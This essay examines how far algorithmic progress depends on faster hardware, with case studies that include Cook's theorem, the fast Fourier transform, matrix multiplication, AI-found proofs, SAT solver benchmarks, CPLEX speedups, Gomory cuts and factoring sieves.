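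Other fields fit this pattern less well. Koch and colleagues found that the algorithms in mixed-integer solvers improved about 50-fold between 2001 and 2020, far more than those for linear programming, even though the solvers rely heavily on the older linear-programming methods. In logic solving, parallel hardware hasn't automatically led to deeply parallel algorithms. Edwards reports in *Study of Fine-Grained, Irregular Parallel Applications on a Many-Core Processor* that most work on parallel solvers has given processors large, nearly independent pieces of the search. According to Edwards, splitting the work much more finely could make existing serial solvers up to 382 times faster on some problems, which suggests researchers had left a large opportunity unused.

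Progress on textbook algorithms slowed much too early for Hanson's explanation to account for it. Sherry and Thompson found that researchers improved the algorithms for 34 percent of known problems in the 1970s and for a smaller share in later decades, but serial processors kept speeding up rapidly until about 2004. Progress more probably slowed because there was less left to improve. *The Impact of Approximation on Algorithmic Progress* cites an analysis in which about half of the problems already had algorithms with the best possible growth rate.

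The move towards parallel algorithms also began early, some twenty years before serial hardware slowed. Tontici (2024), in *Progress in Parallel Algorithms*, finds that more problems have seen parallel improvements than serial ones since the 1980s. Most of the new parallel algorithms did not improve on the known growth rates.

Even the evidence in Hanson's favour has another possible explanation. Researchers may prefer to work on methods suited to the machines that are improving fastest. Progress in serial algorithms would then slow because researchers had moved to other methods, not because they could no longer test serial ideas. If all hardware had stopped improving at the same time, researchers would have lost that reason to move, and more of them might even have worked on serial algorithms.

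### When scarcity helps

Abundant computing can also make people careless. Hooker argues that programmers neglected efficiency for decades because they expected faster chips to make up for slow software, and that many easy improvements therefore remain available.

When computing is scarce, it is worth the effort to write efficient programs. Lu and Yang describe how designers of linear-programming software worked within the limits of CPUs by reducing the number of steps and arranging data to suit the processor's memory. The resulting software was so efficient that it is hard for GPU solvers to beat. US export controls restricted the Chinese AI company DeepSeek's access to advanced chips, and some people think this scarcity similarly pushed the company to make its models efficient.

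A hardware freeze might therefore speed up the removal of waste from programs at first. If a typical program ran 100 times slower than it needed to, removing the waste would equal 6.6 doublings of hardware speed, or about 13 years of growth at one doubling every two years. Once the waste was gone, further gains would require better methods, which people would have to find using existing machines.

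## Results in theoretical computer science

Progress in theoretical computer science should have been the algorithmic progress most able to continue if hardware had stopped improving. Researchers in this field prove how much time or memory a problem needs, and a faster computer doesn't make a proof on paper more convincing. The record mostly supports this expectation for the discovery of results, but much less for their practical use. In the 2020s, AI systems also began to find algorithms and proofs, so even discovery now depends partly on computing power.

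### Six results and the computing behind them

In 1971 Stephen Cook proved that satisfiability is NP-complete. The satisfiability problem asks whether any choice of true and false for the variables in a logical formula makes the formula true. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. Cook showed how to translate every problem in NP into satisfiability, so a polynomial-time algorithm for satisfiability would solve them all. His proof represents the computer's check as a table with one row per step, then builds a formula that can be made true exactly when every row follows from the row before. The argument applies to any computer, so Cook did not need to run one. Leonid Levin independently found much the same result in the Soviet Union, where computers were scarcer.

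Adi Shamir's 1990 proof that IP = PSPACE did not depend on faster hardware. PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. IP contains the problems for which a powerful but untrustworthy prover can convince a checker with little time who can toss coins and ask questions. Shamir proved that these are the same problems. The main trick is to turn a logical formula into a polynomial, which the checker tests at random points. Two different polynomials of low degree agree at only a few points, so the checker almost certainly detects a false claim. Several groups found the key steps within weeks of one another in late 1989, and computers helped mainly by letting them spread the news by email.

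In 2025 Ryan Williams proved that any computation taking t steps on a multitape Turing machine, a standard mathematical model of a computer, can be done with about √(t log t) memory. The best earlier bound, from the 1970s, was about t / log t. For a trillion steps, ignoring constant factors, the bound falls from about 25 billion memory cells to about 6 million. The low-memory version takes far too long to be practical. Williams built on a memory-saving method that James Cook and Ian Mertz had recently found for a different problem, and both results came from reasoning alone.

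The other three results are algorithms that someone could in principle use. In 2002 Manindra Agrawal, Neeraj Kayal and Nitin Saxena found the first method that always decides whether a number is prime in time polynomial in its number of digits, without relying on chance or an unproven assumption. They started from Fermat's theorem that if p is prime, aᵖ − a is a multiple of p for every whole number a. Some composite numbers pass that test too, so they used a polynomial version that only primes pass and showed how to check it quickly. Computers played a small part. Students at the same institute had used them to check a related conjecture for numbers up to 10 billion, but the published proof doesn't rely on that conjecture. People who need large primes for encryption still mostly use randomised tests from the 1970s, which are much faster and have a negligible chance of error.

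In 2015 László Babai announced a new algorithm for graph isomorphism, the problem of deciding whether two networks are identical apart from the labels on their points. For networks with n points, his bound on the running time grows like 2 to a fixed power of log n, far slower than earlier bounds, which grew roughly like 2 to the power √n. Harald Helfgott found an error in the analysis in January 2017, and Babai repaired it within days. The analysis relied on the classification of finite simple groups, a list of the basic building blocks of symmetry, a few of which mathematicians had constructed using computers. László Pyber later removed the need for the classification. In practice, programs dating back to the early 1980s already handled nearly all the networks people wanted to compare.

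Maximum flow is the problem of finding how much traffic a network can carry between two points when every link has a limited capacity. In 2022 Li Chen, Rasmus Kyng and four colleagues proved that an algorithm can solve it in m^(1+o(1)) steps, where m is the number of links. The o(1) term shrinks towards zero as the network grows, so on huge networks the running time grows only slightly faster than the time needed to read the input. On networks of ordinary size the extra factor can be large, and older methods remain the usual choice. The proof draws on interior-point methods for linear programming. If faster computers helped to revive those methods in the 1980s, they also contributed indirectly to this result.

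### The fast Fourier transform

The fast Fourier transform came into wide use about 160 years after its discovery. A Fourier transform breaks a signal into waves of different frequencies, and calculating it directly from n measurements takes about n² steps. Around 1805, Carl Friedrich Gauss was calculating an asteroid's orbit from 12 positions. He found that he could split the positions into smaller groups, transform each group and combine the results. With groups of 3 and 4, the work falls from 12 × 12 = 144 steps to 12 × (3 + 4) = 84, a speedup of 1.7 times. Gauss didn't publish the method, and few people noticed it when it appeared in his collected works in 1866.

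In 1942 Gordon Danielson and Cornelius Lanczos published a similar method for hand calculation. They estimated that it took 10 minutes to compute 8 coefficients and 140 minutes to compute 64. James Cooley and John Tukey rediscovered the idea in 1965, and within a few years engineers and scientists were using it widely. One motive was to detect underground nuclear tests from seismometer records, which contained far more measurements than anyone would transform by hand. When the number of measurements, n, is a power of 2, repeated splitting takes about n log₂ n steps. For 4,096 measurements, that is about 49,000 steps instead of 17 million, or 341 times fewer.

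Computers therefore made the method much more valuable, but slow machines don't fully explain the delay in its adoption. The method already cuts the work about tenfold for 64 measurements, enough to be worth using by hand. Danielson and Lanczos had published it in an accessible journal, but most people who needed it didn't know about it. The method would have stayed in use even if hardware had stopped improving in 1965, though if hardware had stopped improving in 1940, it would probably have remained a specialist's trick for saving a few hours.

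### How typical textbook problems improved

Famous theorems may not be typical. Sherry and Thompson chose the 113 problems in their survey more systematically. They compared courses at 20 leading universities, picked 11 commonly taught subjects, and took one textbook per subject for each decade since the 1960s. This gave them 57 textbooks, because some subjects had none in the early decades. They traced the problems in these books through more than 1,137 research papers, and counted a new algorithm as an improvement only if it lowered the growth rate of the worst-case running time. On average, a problem had eight algorithms but only 1.44 improvements on the first one.

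These rules exclude approximate methods, memory savings, and parallel versions that spread the same work over more processors, so the survey comes close to measuring theoretical progress alone.

For inputs of a thousand items, algorithms for 18 percent of the problems improved faster than hardware did. The share rises to 30 percent for a million items and 43 percent for a billion. Larger inputs made little difference for the half or so of the problems whose algorithms hardly improved. The same theorems apply at every size, so the whole rise comes from larger inputs. Researchers found many of these algorithms in the 1970s, when a billion items was far more than ordinary computers could handle.

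Improvements came in rare, large jumps. An algorithm that took n³ steps had, on average, a 1.55 percent chance each year of being replaced by one that took n². The largest jumps replaced exponential time with polynomial time. One example is the optimal binary search tree, which arranges records so that those looked up most often take the fewest comparisons to find. Trying every arrangement takes exponential time. Sherry and Thompson date both a polynomial-time method and one that takes n log n steps to 1971, and they know of no better exact method since.

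Jumps of this kind can help a great deal even on a slow machine. Suppose a computer can carry out a million steps in an acceptable time. If a method takes 2ⁿ steps for n items, the computer can handle about 20 items, and one a million times faster can handle about 40. A method that takes n³ steps can handle 100 items on the slow machine. Gordon says that no amount of better hardware can match such a change.

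The maximum subarray problem shows a similar benefit, though it doesn't involve exponential running times. The task is to find the unbroken stretch of a list of numbers with the largest sum. Ulf Grenander's first method, in 1977, took n³ steps for a list of n numbers. Within two years he and Michael Shamos had reduced this to n² and then n log n, and in 1982 Joseph Kadane found a method that passes through the list once. A slow machine that can handle 100 numbers with the first method can handle a million with Kadane's.

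### Matrix multiplication and proofs without practical use

A proven improvement can also be useless on any machine. A matrix is a table of numbers, and the textbook way to multiply two n-by-n matrices takes n³ multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply two 2-by-2 matrices with 7 multiplications instead of 8. The method also works when the entries are themselves matrices, so it can split a large problem repeatedly. Each doubling of n then multiplies the work by 7 instead of 8, so the work grows as n^2.81.

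Strassen's method needs 18 additions at each split, where the textbook method needs 4. One split reduces the total number of operations only if the matrices have more than 15 rows. On real computers the crossover size is usually hundreds of rows or more, because the extra additions move a lot of data in and out of memory. Above that size the savings are modest. Ten splits, enough for about a thousand rows, reduce the number of multiplications by a factor of 3.8.

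Mathematicians then looked for the lowest possible exponent, which they call ω. They had reached 2.55 by 1981 and 2.376 by 1987, and Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, puts the best value by 2024 at about 2.371. Even if the newer methods had no extra overhead, lowering the exponent from 2.376 to 2.371 would reduce the work for matrices with a million rows by only about 7 percent.

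*Improving the Leading Constant of Matrix Multiplication* (Alman and Yu, 2024) explains that the overhead is enormous. Researchers design a scheme for multiplying small matrices with b rows and apply it repeatedly to larger ones, as Strassen did with b = 2. The standard analysis gives a constant factor of about b², and better exponents tend to need a larger b. If b were 1,000, the constant could be about a million. A method with an exponent of 2.37 would then beat the textbook method only on matrices with more than about 3 billion rows, and multiplying one pair of that size would take around 4 × 10²⁸ operations.

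Methods that are impractical themselves can still lead to something useful. In *(Approximate) Matrix Multiplication via Convolutions*, Pratt, Uffenheimer and Weinstein (2025) describe an exact method that takes about n^2.89 steps and uses fast Fourier transforms instead of Strassen's repeated splitting. It is faster than the standard method only on impractically large matrices, but they built on it to develop a faster approximate method intended for practical use.

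### Computers and large inputs in theory research

Some proofs need a computer. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions differ. They used about 1,200 hours of computer time to check nearly 2,000 arrangements of regions. A machine 100 times slower would have needed about 14 years. In the 1990s Neil Robertson and colleagues found a simpler proof and an algorithm that colours a map of n regions in about n² steps, but they also relied on a computer to check 633 arrangements. With the machines of 1950, theorists would probably have had to wait for a different proof.

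Computers have also helped with less famous results. In 2002 Uri Zwick used a computer to prove how close certain approximation algorithms always come to the best solution. Researchers who lowered the matrix multiplication exponent after 2010 used computers to solve the large optimisation problems that determine the best exponent for each construction. Most of these calculations were small compared with what other scientists were running at the time.

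Faster machines also influence which questions people ask. Grenander wanted to find patterns in digitised images, but the two-dimensional problem was too slow to solve, so he turned to the version for lists, now called the maximum subarray problem. A mid-1950s model of the Soviet rail network, with 44 points and 105 links, prompted the first maximum-flow algorithms. Nobody would need an almost-linear algorithm for a network that small. Fewer people might have looked for one without computers that can store networks with billions of links.

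But theorists also work on improvements for which there is no practical demand. They spent nearly four decades lowering the exponent of matrix multiplication from 2.376 to 2.371, with no prospect of making programs faster. Demand probably has more effect on how many people work on a problem than on whether anyone works on it at all.

### Algorithms and proofs found by AI systems

AI systems depend on hardware much more directly than theorists do. In 2022 DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, presented AlphaTensor, which plays a game to search for ways to multiply matrices. A three-dimensional table of numbers represents the matrix multiplication. Each move subtracts a simple pattern from the table and uses one multiplication of numbers, and the aim is to turn every entry into zero in as few moves as possible. For 4-by-4 matrices of zeros and ones, in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0, AlphaTensor found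 a scheme with 47 multiplications, compared with 49 for Strassen's method. It also reduced the count for 5-by-5 matrices in the same arithmetic from 98 to 96. Within days Manuel Kauers and Jakob Moosbauer reduced it to 95 with a conventional computer search that started from AlphaTensor's scheme.

AlphaEvolve, a later DeepMind system, uses language models to propose changes to a program and automatic tests to select the best versions. Kasanmascheff reports in *OpenAI Claims to Have Found the Fundamental Speed Limit of Matrix Multiplication* that AlphaEvolve found a scheme in 2025 that multiplies 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers using 48 multiplications. Applied repeatedly, the scheme gives an exponent of about 2.79, which mathematicians had already reached by 1979. The scheme was new because it worked at such a small size.

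In 2026 OpenAI began publishing proofs in large numbers. Its *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presents ten results from an early version of its Astra model. The text Astra generated to find the solutions would have cost about $2,000 in total at the prices of another OpenAI model. Willison (2026) reads the figure as the price of each solution, and points out that OpenAI didn't disclose how much it spent on problems it failed to solve. On either reading, the figure excludes the cost of training the model.

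The largest release came in October 2026, with 722 manuscripts in 372 families of related results. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI had given an unreleased model about 4,000 problems, so it published about one family for every eleven problems. The average result took as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. Fortnow's *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) lists 40 families in theoretical computer science. One of these, related to Williams's theorem, includes a claimed method for simulating t steps of a one-tape Turing machine in about t^(2/5) memory.

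Some of these results are more trustworthy than others. OpenAI supplied many of them with proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. This check is strong evidence, but someone still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the claim. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, wrote the day after the release that humans had apparently understood almost none of the proofs yet. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that one preprint was withdrawn because a sign error ruined its argument, and the other two because they depended on that argument. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* adds that OpenAI corrected 14 other papers and said it had published about half of the results without fully verifying them.

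The October claim about matrix multiplication has stood up well. The model lowered the upper bound on the exponent ω to 9/4, or 2.25. Its proof shows that suitable algorithms exist without constructing them, but *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (2026) gives an explicit algorithm that reaches the same exponent, and Maier reports that other mathematicians have extended the result. In November 2026 OpenAI claimed that no algorithm can achieve an exponent below 9/4. At the end of that month, Maier knew of no specialist who had publicly assessed the 111-page proof, and the Lean version covered only methods that avoid division. According to Kasanmascheff, the mathematician Zhi-Wei Sun claims that the exponent is 2, so at least one of the two claims must be wrong.

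These results have little or no practical value so far. *What the Machine Invented* (2026) notes that the October proof gives no matrix size at which the method would be competitive. Another manuscript claims a method for computing the Fourier transform of n measurements in fewer than n log n steps. Aaronson gives the new running time as roughly n (log n)^0.9999999999999. For a billion measurements, that saves about one step in three trillion. For the new method to be twice as fast, n would have to be a number whose length in binary digits is about 2 to the power of ten trillion. No computer could hold that many measurements, however much hardware improved.

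OpenAI has since announced a result closer to Cook's theorem. UA.News' *OpenAI presents three claimed scientific results* reports that the company claims to have disproved the exponential time hypothesis, the widely believed conjecture that satisfiability takes exponential time in the worst case. A group that includes Williams agreed to check and explain the proof. Even if the proof is correct, a subexponential algorithm can still be far too slow to use.

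Three hours of ChatGPT Pro uses little computing, but someone had to train the model first. If hardware had stopped improving in 2005, theorists would have had no such system. If it stopped improving in late 2026, they could still run the existing model on new problems using existing chips. Checking the answers also takes computing and effort. Epoch AI describes an 18-page proof by an OpenAI model that grew to 1.2 million lines when people translated it into Lean, mainly because the proof relied on a deep earlier result.

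People might have found some of these proofs anyway. Aaronson writes that many of his colleagues had been closing in on one of the quantum computing results. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) describes three computer scientists who hurried out a milestone result of their own because of rumours that an AI proof was coming. Without AI, such results might have come only a few years later. This is harder to argue for the 9/4 bound, because mathematicians had been stuck near 2.37 for decades and the model used a completely different approach.

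### What frozen hardware would have changed

If hardware had stopped improving in 1970, Cook, Shamir, Agrawal's group and Williams would very probably still have found their results, because none of the proofs needed a faster machine. Babai would probably still have found his algorithm. The maximum-flow result is less certain, since larger computers contributed to both the demand for it and some of its methods. Theorists would have missed the results that AI systems found, or waited for people to find them, and Appel and Haken's proof would have taken much longer. Few of the hand-proved theorems that fill most textbooks seem likely to have been lost.

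How much a hardware freeze in 1970 would have slowed the adoption of an algorithm depends on the algorithm's overhead. Scientists were already using the fast Fourier transform on the machines of the 1960s, so a freeze would not have stopped them. It would have held back Strassen's method, because multiplying matrices with 500 rows means storing about 750,000 numbers, more than most computers of 1970 could keep in main memory. A freeze would have made little difference to the use of the new primality test or the almost-linear flow algorithm, which people rarely use even on modern hardware.

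The benefit would have fallen much more. If people always solve the largest problem they can, replacing one polynomial running time with a lower one yields a gain equal to a fixed power of C, the number of steps a machine can carry out in the time available. If C had stayed at a million instead of growing to a trillion, the gain would therefore have been exactly half as many doublings, whatever the two running times. For Kadane's method, the gain would have been a factor of 10¹² instead of 10²⁴.

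The same calculation is misleading when the old algorithm takes exponential time. Suppose a new algorithm cuts the running time from 2ⁿ to n³. The gain is equivalent to about 80 doublings of hardware speed with a budget of a million steps and about 9,960 with a trillion, so freezing hardware at a million steps appears to remove 99 percent of the benefit. But even 80 doublings would take 160 years at one every two years, and users with the frozen hardware could still solve problems with 100 items instead of 20.

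## Solvers for logic, optimisation, factoring and physics

Satisfiability problems may take exponential time to solve in the worst case, but programs called SAT solvers quickly solve many of the large ones that engineers get from chip design and scheduling. Theorists can't yet explain why these programs do so well, so people who write SAT solvers, or the optimisation software that airlines and factories use, have to test them on hundreds of problems to find out what works. Faster machines can help by speeding up these tests, which someone writing a proof doesn't need to run.

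### How clause learning works

A SAT solver looks for a choice of true and false that satisfies every clause in a formula. A clause is a list of alternatives, at least one of which must hold. Take a formula with five variables, A to E, and three clauses:

- Clause 1: C is false or D is true.
- Clause 2: C is false or E is true.
- Clause 3: A is false, D is false or E is false.

B appears in none of them. It stands for the many variables in a real formula that have nothing to do with a particular mistake. A solver with clause learning might proceed like this:

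1. It sets A, B and C to true, one after another. No clause forces these choices.
2. Because C is true, clause 1 forces D to be true and clause 2 forces E to be true.
3. A, D and E are now all true, which violates clause 3.
4. The solver traces the contradiction backwards. D and E both followed from C, so A and C can't both be true.
5. It adds a new clause, "A is false or C is false". It then undoes its choices for B and C, keeps A true, and uses the new clause to set C to false.

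The standard method of the early 1990s, called DPLL after its four inventors, also carries out steps 1 to 3, but then changes C to false without recording what caused the contradiction. If it later has to change B, it may set C to true again and run into the same contradiction. With twenty irrelevant variables between A and C, it could repeat the mistake about a million times, which the learned clause prevents.

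Learned clauses take up memory, and the solver has to keep checking them. A clause can force a value only when all but one of its alternatives have failed, so newer solvers watch just two alternatives in each clause and ignore the rest until one of the two fails. They also delete learned clauses that don't seem useful. According to *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, solvers that combined clause learning with such techniques took over from DPLL in the late 1990s.

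### Old and new logic solvers on old and new machines

Fichte and colleagues tested how much these advances depend on the machine. They ran three solvers from 1996 to 2003 and three from 2016 and 2019 on both a 1999 computer with a 467 MHz Pentium III processor and a 2019 computer with a 2.6 GHz Xeon. They gave each solver 200 formulas, with a limit of 900 seconds and 512 megabytes of memory per formula.

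| Solver | Solved on 1999 machine | Solved on 2019 machine |
|---|---|---|
| Grasp (1996) | 73 | 76 |
| zChaff (2001) | 48 | 71 |
| siege (2003) | 37 | 93 |
| Glucose (2016) | 106 | 188 |
| CaDiCaL (2019) | 98 | 190 |
| MapleSat19 (2019) | 77 | 195 |

The new solvers on the old machine solved 94 formulas on average, and the old solvers on the new machine solved 80. Each group solved 124 formulas if we count every formula that at least one of its solvers could handle. Fichte and colleagues conclude that algorithms have mattered at least as much as hardware.

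Old solvers on the old machine solved an average of 53 formulas. The new machine alone added 27 and the new solvers alone added 41, but the two together added 138. About half of the joint gain therefore appeared only when new solvers ran on new hardware. Counts of solved formulas don't translate directly into speedups, and a different set of formulas would give a different split.

Fichte and colleagues wanted formulas that were neither too hard for the old solvers nor too easy for the new ones, and they excluded recent competition formulas because some were too large for the 1999 machine. Developers had long tuned their solvers on the chosen set, which may favour the newer programs. Both machines ran modern operating systems and compilers. Several old solvers had been lost or no longer ran, and the team left out parallel solvers because the old hardware offered too little parallelism.

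Clause learning did not depend on the newer machine. Grasp already used it and solved almost as many formulas on the 1999 computer as on the 2019 one. The computer scientist Donald Knuth made a cleaner comparison possible by writing solvers of several generations in a uniform style, without hardware tricks. On the 1999 computer, his DPLL program solved 6 formulas and his clause-learning program solved 31. The advantage of clause learning was much larger on the 2019 computer, where the programs solved 4 and 98.

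MapleSat19 won a major competition in 2019, but on the old computer it solved 29 fewer formulas than Glucose. Fichte and colleagues suspect this is partly because its developers tuned it for modern hardware. They chose not to invite developers to enter a repeat of the contest, because people would then optimise modern solvers for old machines and distort the comparison. But such a contest would be more informative about how far solvers could have improved without faster hardware, since researchers stuck with 1999 machines would have optimised for them too.

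A hardware freeze in 1999 would therefore not have affected clause learning, but it would have delayed much of the tuning that followed, because developers would have had to wait longer for their tests or pay for more machines. Some newer techniques would also have been less useful. Inprocessing, for example, keeps simplifying the formula during the search, and it takes advantage of modern processors' ability to carry out many instructions in the time it takes to fetch data from memory.

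### Simplex, branching, cuts and presolve

Suppose a workshop has seven days to make beds and desks. Each piece takes two days and earns the same profit. If we allow fractions, this is a linear program, and the possible plans form a triangle whose corners are no furniture, 3.5 beds and 3.5 desks. If a linear program of this kind has a best plan, at least one corner is a best plan. The simplex method moves from corner to corner and stops when no neighbouring corner is better. Here it might go from no furniture to 3.5 beds and stop.

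Beds and desks must be made in whole numbers, so the real problem is a mixed-integer program. The basic method for these, branch and bound, splits the problem into two branches, one allowing at most three beds and the other requiring at least four. The second branch is impossible, but the first still allows three beds and half a desk, so the solver has to split again and may have to keep splitting. It can abandon a branch once that branch's best fractional plan is no better than a whole-number plan it has already found.

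A cutting plane can avoid this splitting. The time limit means that beds and desks together can't exceed 3.5. Their total must be a whole number, so it can't exceed 3. Adding that limit excludes the 3.5-piece plans without excluding any whole-number plan, and the simplex method then finds a three-piece plan directly. Presolve shrinks the problem before the search begins, for instance by dropping a limit that another limit already implies. Koch and colleagues point out that one such simplification often makes another possible.

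The earliest computers limited the size of the problems people could solve and the methods they could use. Bixby (2012), in *A Brief History of Linear and Mixed-Integer Programming Computation*, reports that solving a diet problem with 21 constraints and 77 variables by hand, using the simplex method, took 120 person-days. In 1953 a machine took about eight hours on a slightly larger version, and much of that time was spent feeding in cards. In the 1960s, one of the first commercial programs for mixed-integer problems ran on a machine with only tape storage. It had to follow each branch of the search to the bottom before trying another, although a different order might have been much better. Bixby writes that the IBM 360 computers of the 1970s let people try methods that would have been unworkable before. If hardware had stopped improving in 1965, some of those methods would have been blocked.

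### What the solver tests measured

Bixby compared versions of the CPLEX linear programming solver from 1988 to 2004 and found an algorithmic speedup of about 3,300-fold. Machines became about 1,600 times faster over the same period. Measured in doublings, algorithms contributed about 52 percent of the combined gain. The 3,300-fold figure uses the fastest of three methods on each problem, so it includes the benefit of having more methods to choose from. Many experts in the 1980s had wrongly thought the simplex method was close to its final form.

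In 2007, Bixby tested twelve versions of CPLEX on 1,892 real-world mixed-integer models. He recompiled each version for the same type of machine and allowed 30,000 seconds per model. He then compared each version with the next on the models that at least one of the two could solve, and multiplied the average speedups to get a total of more than 29,000-fold. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) cites similar tests as showing that speed doubled every 13 months for 21 years, faster than Moore's law. *The Discrete Dantzig Selector* (2015) extends the estimate to 780,000-fold between 1991 and 2015, and gives a hardware gain of about 570,000-fold from 1993 to 2015.

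These figures depend heavily on how the speedups are averaged. Koch and colleagues cite a direct comparison by Andrea Lodi between the 1991 and 2007 versions of CPLEX, the first and last in Bixby's test. The average speedup on 1,734 models was only 67.9-fold. Much of the difference probably comes from models that the early versions could not finish. Bixby left a model out of a step if neither version solved it, while a direct comparison with a time limit does not show how much longer the old version would have needed. Neither figure is the speedup a typical user would have noticed. Lodi's count of solved models is easier to interpret. The 1991 version solved 15 percent of 1,852 models within the time limit, and the 2007 version solved 67 percent on the same hardware.

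Koch and colleagues met the same difficulty when they compared solvers from around 2001 with those of 2020. The average speedup on one standard collection would have been 37-fold with a one-hour limit, but they could have reported 8,125-fold by using a 24-hour limit and a heavy penalty for unsolved problems. They therefore counted only problems that both generations could solve, which gave gains of 9-fold for linear programs and 50-fold for mixed-integer programs. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) puts the combined gain from algorithms and hardware in mixed-integer solving since the early 2000s at between a thousandfold and a millionfold. The width of that range is consistent with how much the measured gain depends on the problems.

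More importantly, no old solver could solve 149 of the 240 mixed-integer problems in the collection within 24 hours, even on the modern computer. The new solvers took 104 seconds on average. Giving the old solvers twelve times as long, a day instead of two hours, made little difference, because they solved only 14 more problems across all the collections. According to Koch and colleagues, an unsolvable problem almost always becomes solvable because of better algorithms, and hardware contributes more once people can solve it.

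The new solvers solved 123 of those 149 problems in under ten minutes. The older hardware was about 20 times slower, so ten minutes would become a little over three hours, or could become about 27 hours if the solver also lost the full benefit of its eight processor cores. Most of these problems would therefore still have been solvable in about a day, provided they fitted in memory. If programmers could have written the same solvers on the machines of 2001, a freeze would have removed relatively little of the benefit.

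That condition is harder to judge, because slower testing makes small improvements harder to find. Koch and colleagues describe much of the progress as many tricks that each help with a particular kind of problem. A freeze in 2001 would probably have delayed many of these tricks, but it would have had less effect on larger ideas that people already knew about.

A hardware freeze would have made the largest linear programs impossible to solve, because an ordinary computer of 2001 could not have handled them. In 2008 researchers published a problem with about 29 million variables and 20 million constraints, and the suitable methods needed around 256 gigabytes of memory. Christian Bliek solved it in 2009 by keeping part of the data outside main memory, and the run took 139 days. About a decade later, newer software on a machine with 88 cores solved it in 16.5 hours.

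### The long wait for Gomory's cuts

Ralph Gomory's cutting planes were neglected for thirty years, which makes them a good test of whether slow hardware explains slow adoption. Cornuéjols (2012), in *The Ongoing Story of Gomory Cuts*, writes that Gomory devised his first method within days in 1957, while working for the US Navy. He solved small problems by hand, then programmed a machine that had memory for about 100 characters and held 120 instructions at a time. He had to swap instruction boards by hand between the simplex steps and the cuts. The machine could solve problems with four or five variables.

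Larger machines showed that Gomory's method solved some problems quickly but ran on and on with others, and he couldn't predict which. In 1960 he published a stronger kind of cut that also worked when only some of the quantities had to be whole numbers. Three years later he described these cuts as "almost completely computationally untested". They stayed that way for another thirty years, while students learned from textbooks that Gomory's cuts were elegant but didn't work well in practice.

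In 1993 Cornuéjols persuaded a doctoral student, Sebastian Ceria, to try Gomory's mixed-integer cuts on MIPLIB, a public collection of mixed-integer problems. Branch and bound alone solved 55 percent of the problems, and adding the cuts raised this to 86 percent. Many specialists did not believe the results. One referee wrote that the paper contained nothing new, and another asked to see the code. The associate editor recommended rejection, but the editor overruled the recommendation. CPLEX added the cuts in 1998 according to Bixby, or 1999 according to Cornuéjols. By 2002, switching off all cutting planes in CPLEX made it 54 times slower on a set of 106 problems, while switching off presolve made it 11 times slower. Switching off only Gomory's mixed-integer cuts made it 2.5 times slower.

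Hardware can explain some of the early disappointment. Cuts make a linear program longer, the solver has to solve it again after adding them, and rounding errors build up. Cornuéjols lists three reasons for the success in 1993: Ceria's program added many cuts at once instead of one at a time, it combined cuts with branching, and linear programming software had become more stable. None of these is simply a faster processor, though adding many cuts at once does need more memory and calculation.

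A mistaken belief about branching had also put people off Gomory cuts. Righini, in *Gomory cuts in branch-and-cut algorithms*, explains that a cut found in one branch may be wrong in another, because it can rely on limits that apply only in the first. Specialists saw this as a major obstacle for many years, until *Gomory cuts revisited* (1996), which came out of the 1993 tests, showed that a simple adjustment makes the cuts valid throughout the search. People could have worked out that adjustment on paper decades earlier.

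The strongest evidence against a hardware explanation comes from the 1980s. According to Bixby, two research teams modified existing commercial solvers to use other kinds of cuts and presolve, and published their results in 1983 and 1987. They solved real-world problems that had seemed intractable with branch and bound alone. Vendors still kept the basic methods of the 1970s until the late 1990s. Bixby attributes this stagnation to the success of the 1970s programs. It was also hard to build new methods on top of those programs, because most were closed systems. The roughly tenfold jump of 1998 came when CPLEX added as many of the neglected ideas as possible in one version.

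Large test sets helped to end the delay. Cuts make some problems much faster to solve and do little for others, so a few examples would not have convinced a sceptical field. But building a collection like MIPLIB depended more on people gathering and sharing problems than on fast machines. A hardware freeze in 1983 might have delayed Gomory's cuts by some years, because each test would have taken longer and linear programming software might have matured more slowly. The cuts might well have reached commercial solvers by 2000 anyway, since most of the actual delay had little to do with hardware.

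### Factoring and the crossover between two sieves

Factoring means finding the prime numbers that multiply to give a certain number. Modern methods look for two different squares that leave the same remainder when divided by that number. To factor 1,649, for example, we can start by squaring numbers just above its square root. Dividing 41² by 1,649 leaves a remainder of 32, and dividing 43² leaves 200. Neither remainder is a square, but their product is 6,400, or 80². So (41 × 43)² and 80² leave the same remainder. Dividing 41 × 43 by 1,649 leaves 114, and the difference between 114 and 80 is 34, which shares the factor 17 with 1,649, so 1,649 is 17 × 97.

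The trick needs remainders whose prime factors are all small, such as 32 and 200, because these are easy to combine into a square. The quadratic sieve, which Carl Pomerance invented in the early 1980s, finds them efficiently among numbers not much larger than the square root of the target. The number field sieve uses more advanced algebra to search among smaller numbers, which are more likely to have only small prime factors. It also has more overhead, so it is slower on small targets.

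To factor a number n, the quadratic sieve takes roughly exp(√(ln n · ln ln n)) steps, and the number field sieve takes roughly exp(1.923 (ln n)^(1/3) (ln ln n)^(2/3)). The table compares the two formulas.

| Length of number | Faster method | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 100 digits | quadratic sieve | about 3-fold |
| 125 digits | equal | none |
| 200 digits | number field sieve | about 30-fold |
| 250 digits | number field sieve | about 270-fold |

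The formulas leave out terms that depend on the program, so the real crossover size could easily be tens of digits away from 125. Still, 125 is close to what people expected at the time. *Cryptography*, a 1990s textbook, mentions speculation that the number field sieve might be faster above 125 to 130 digits.

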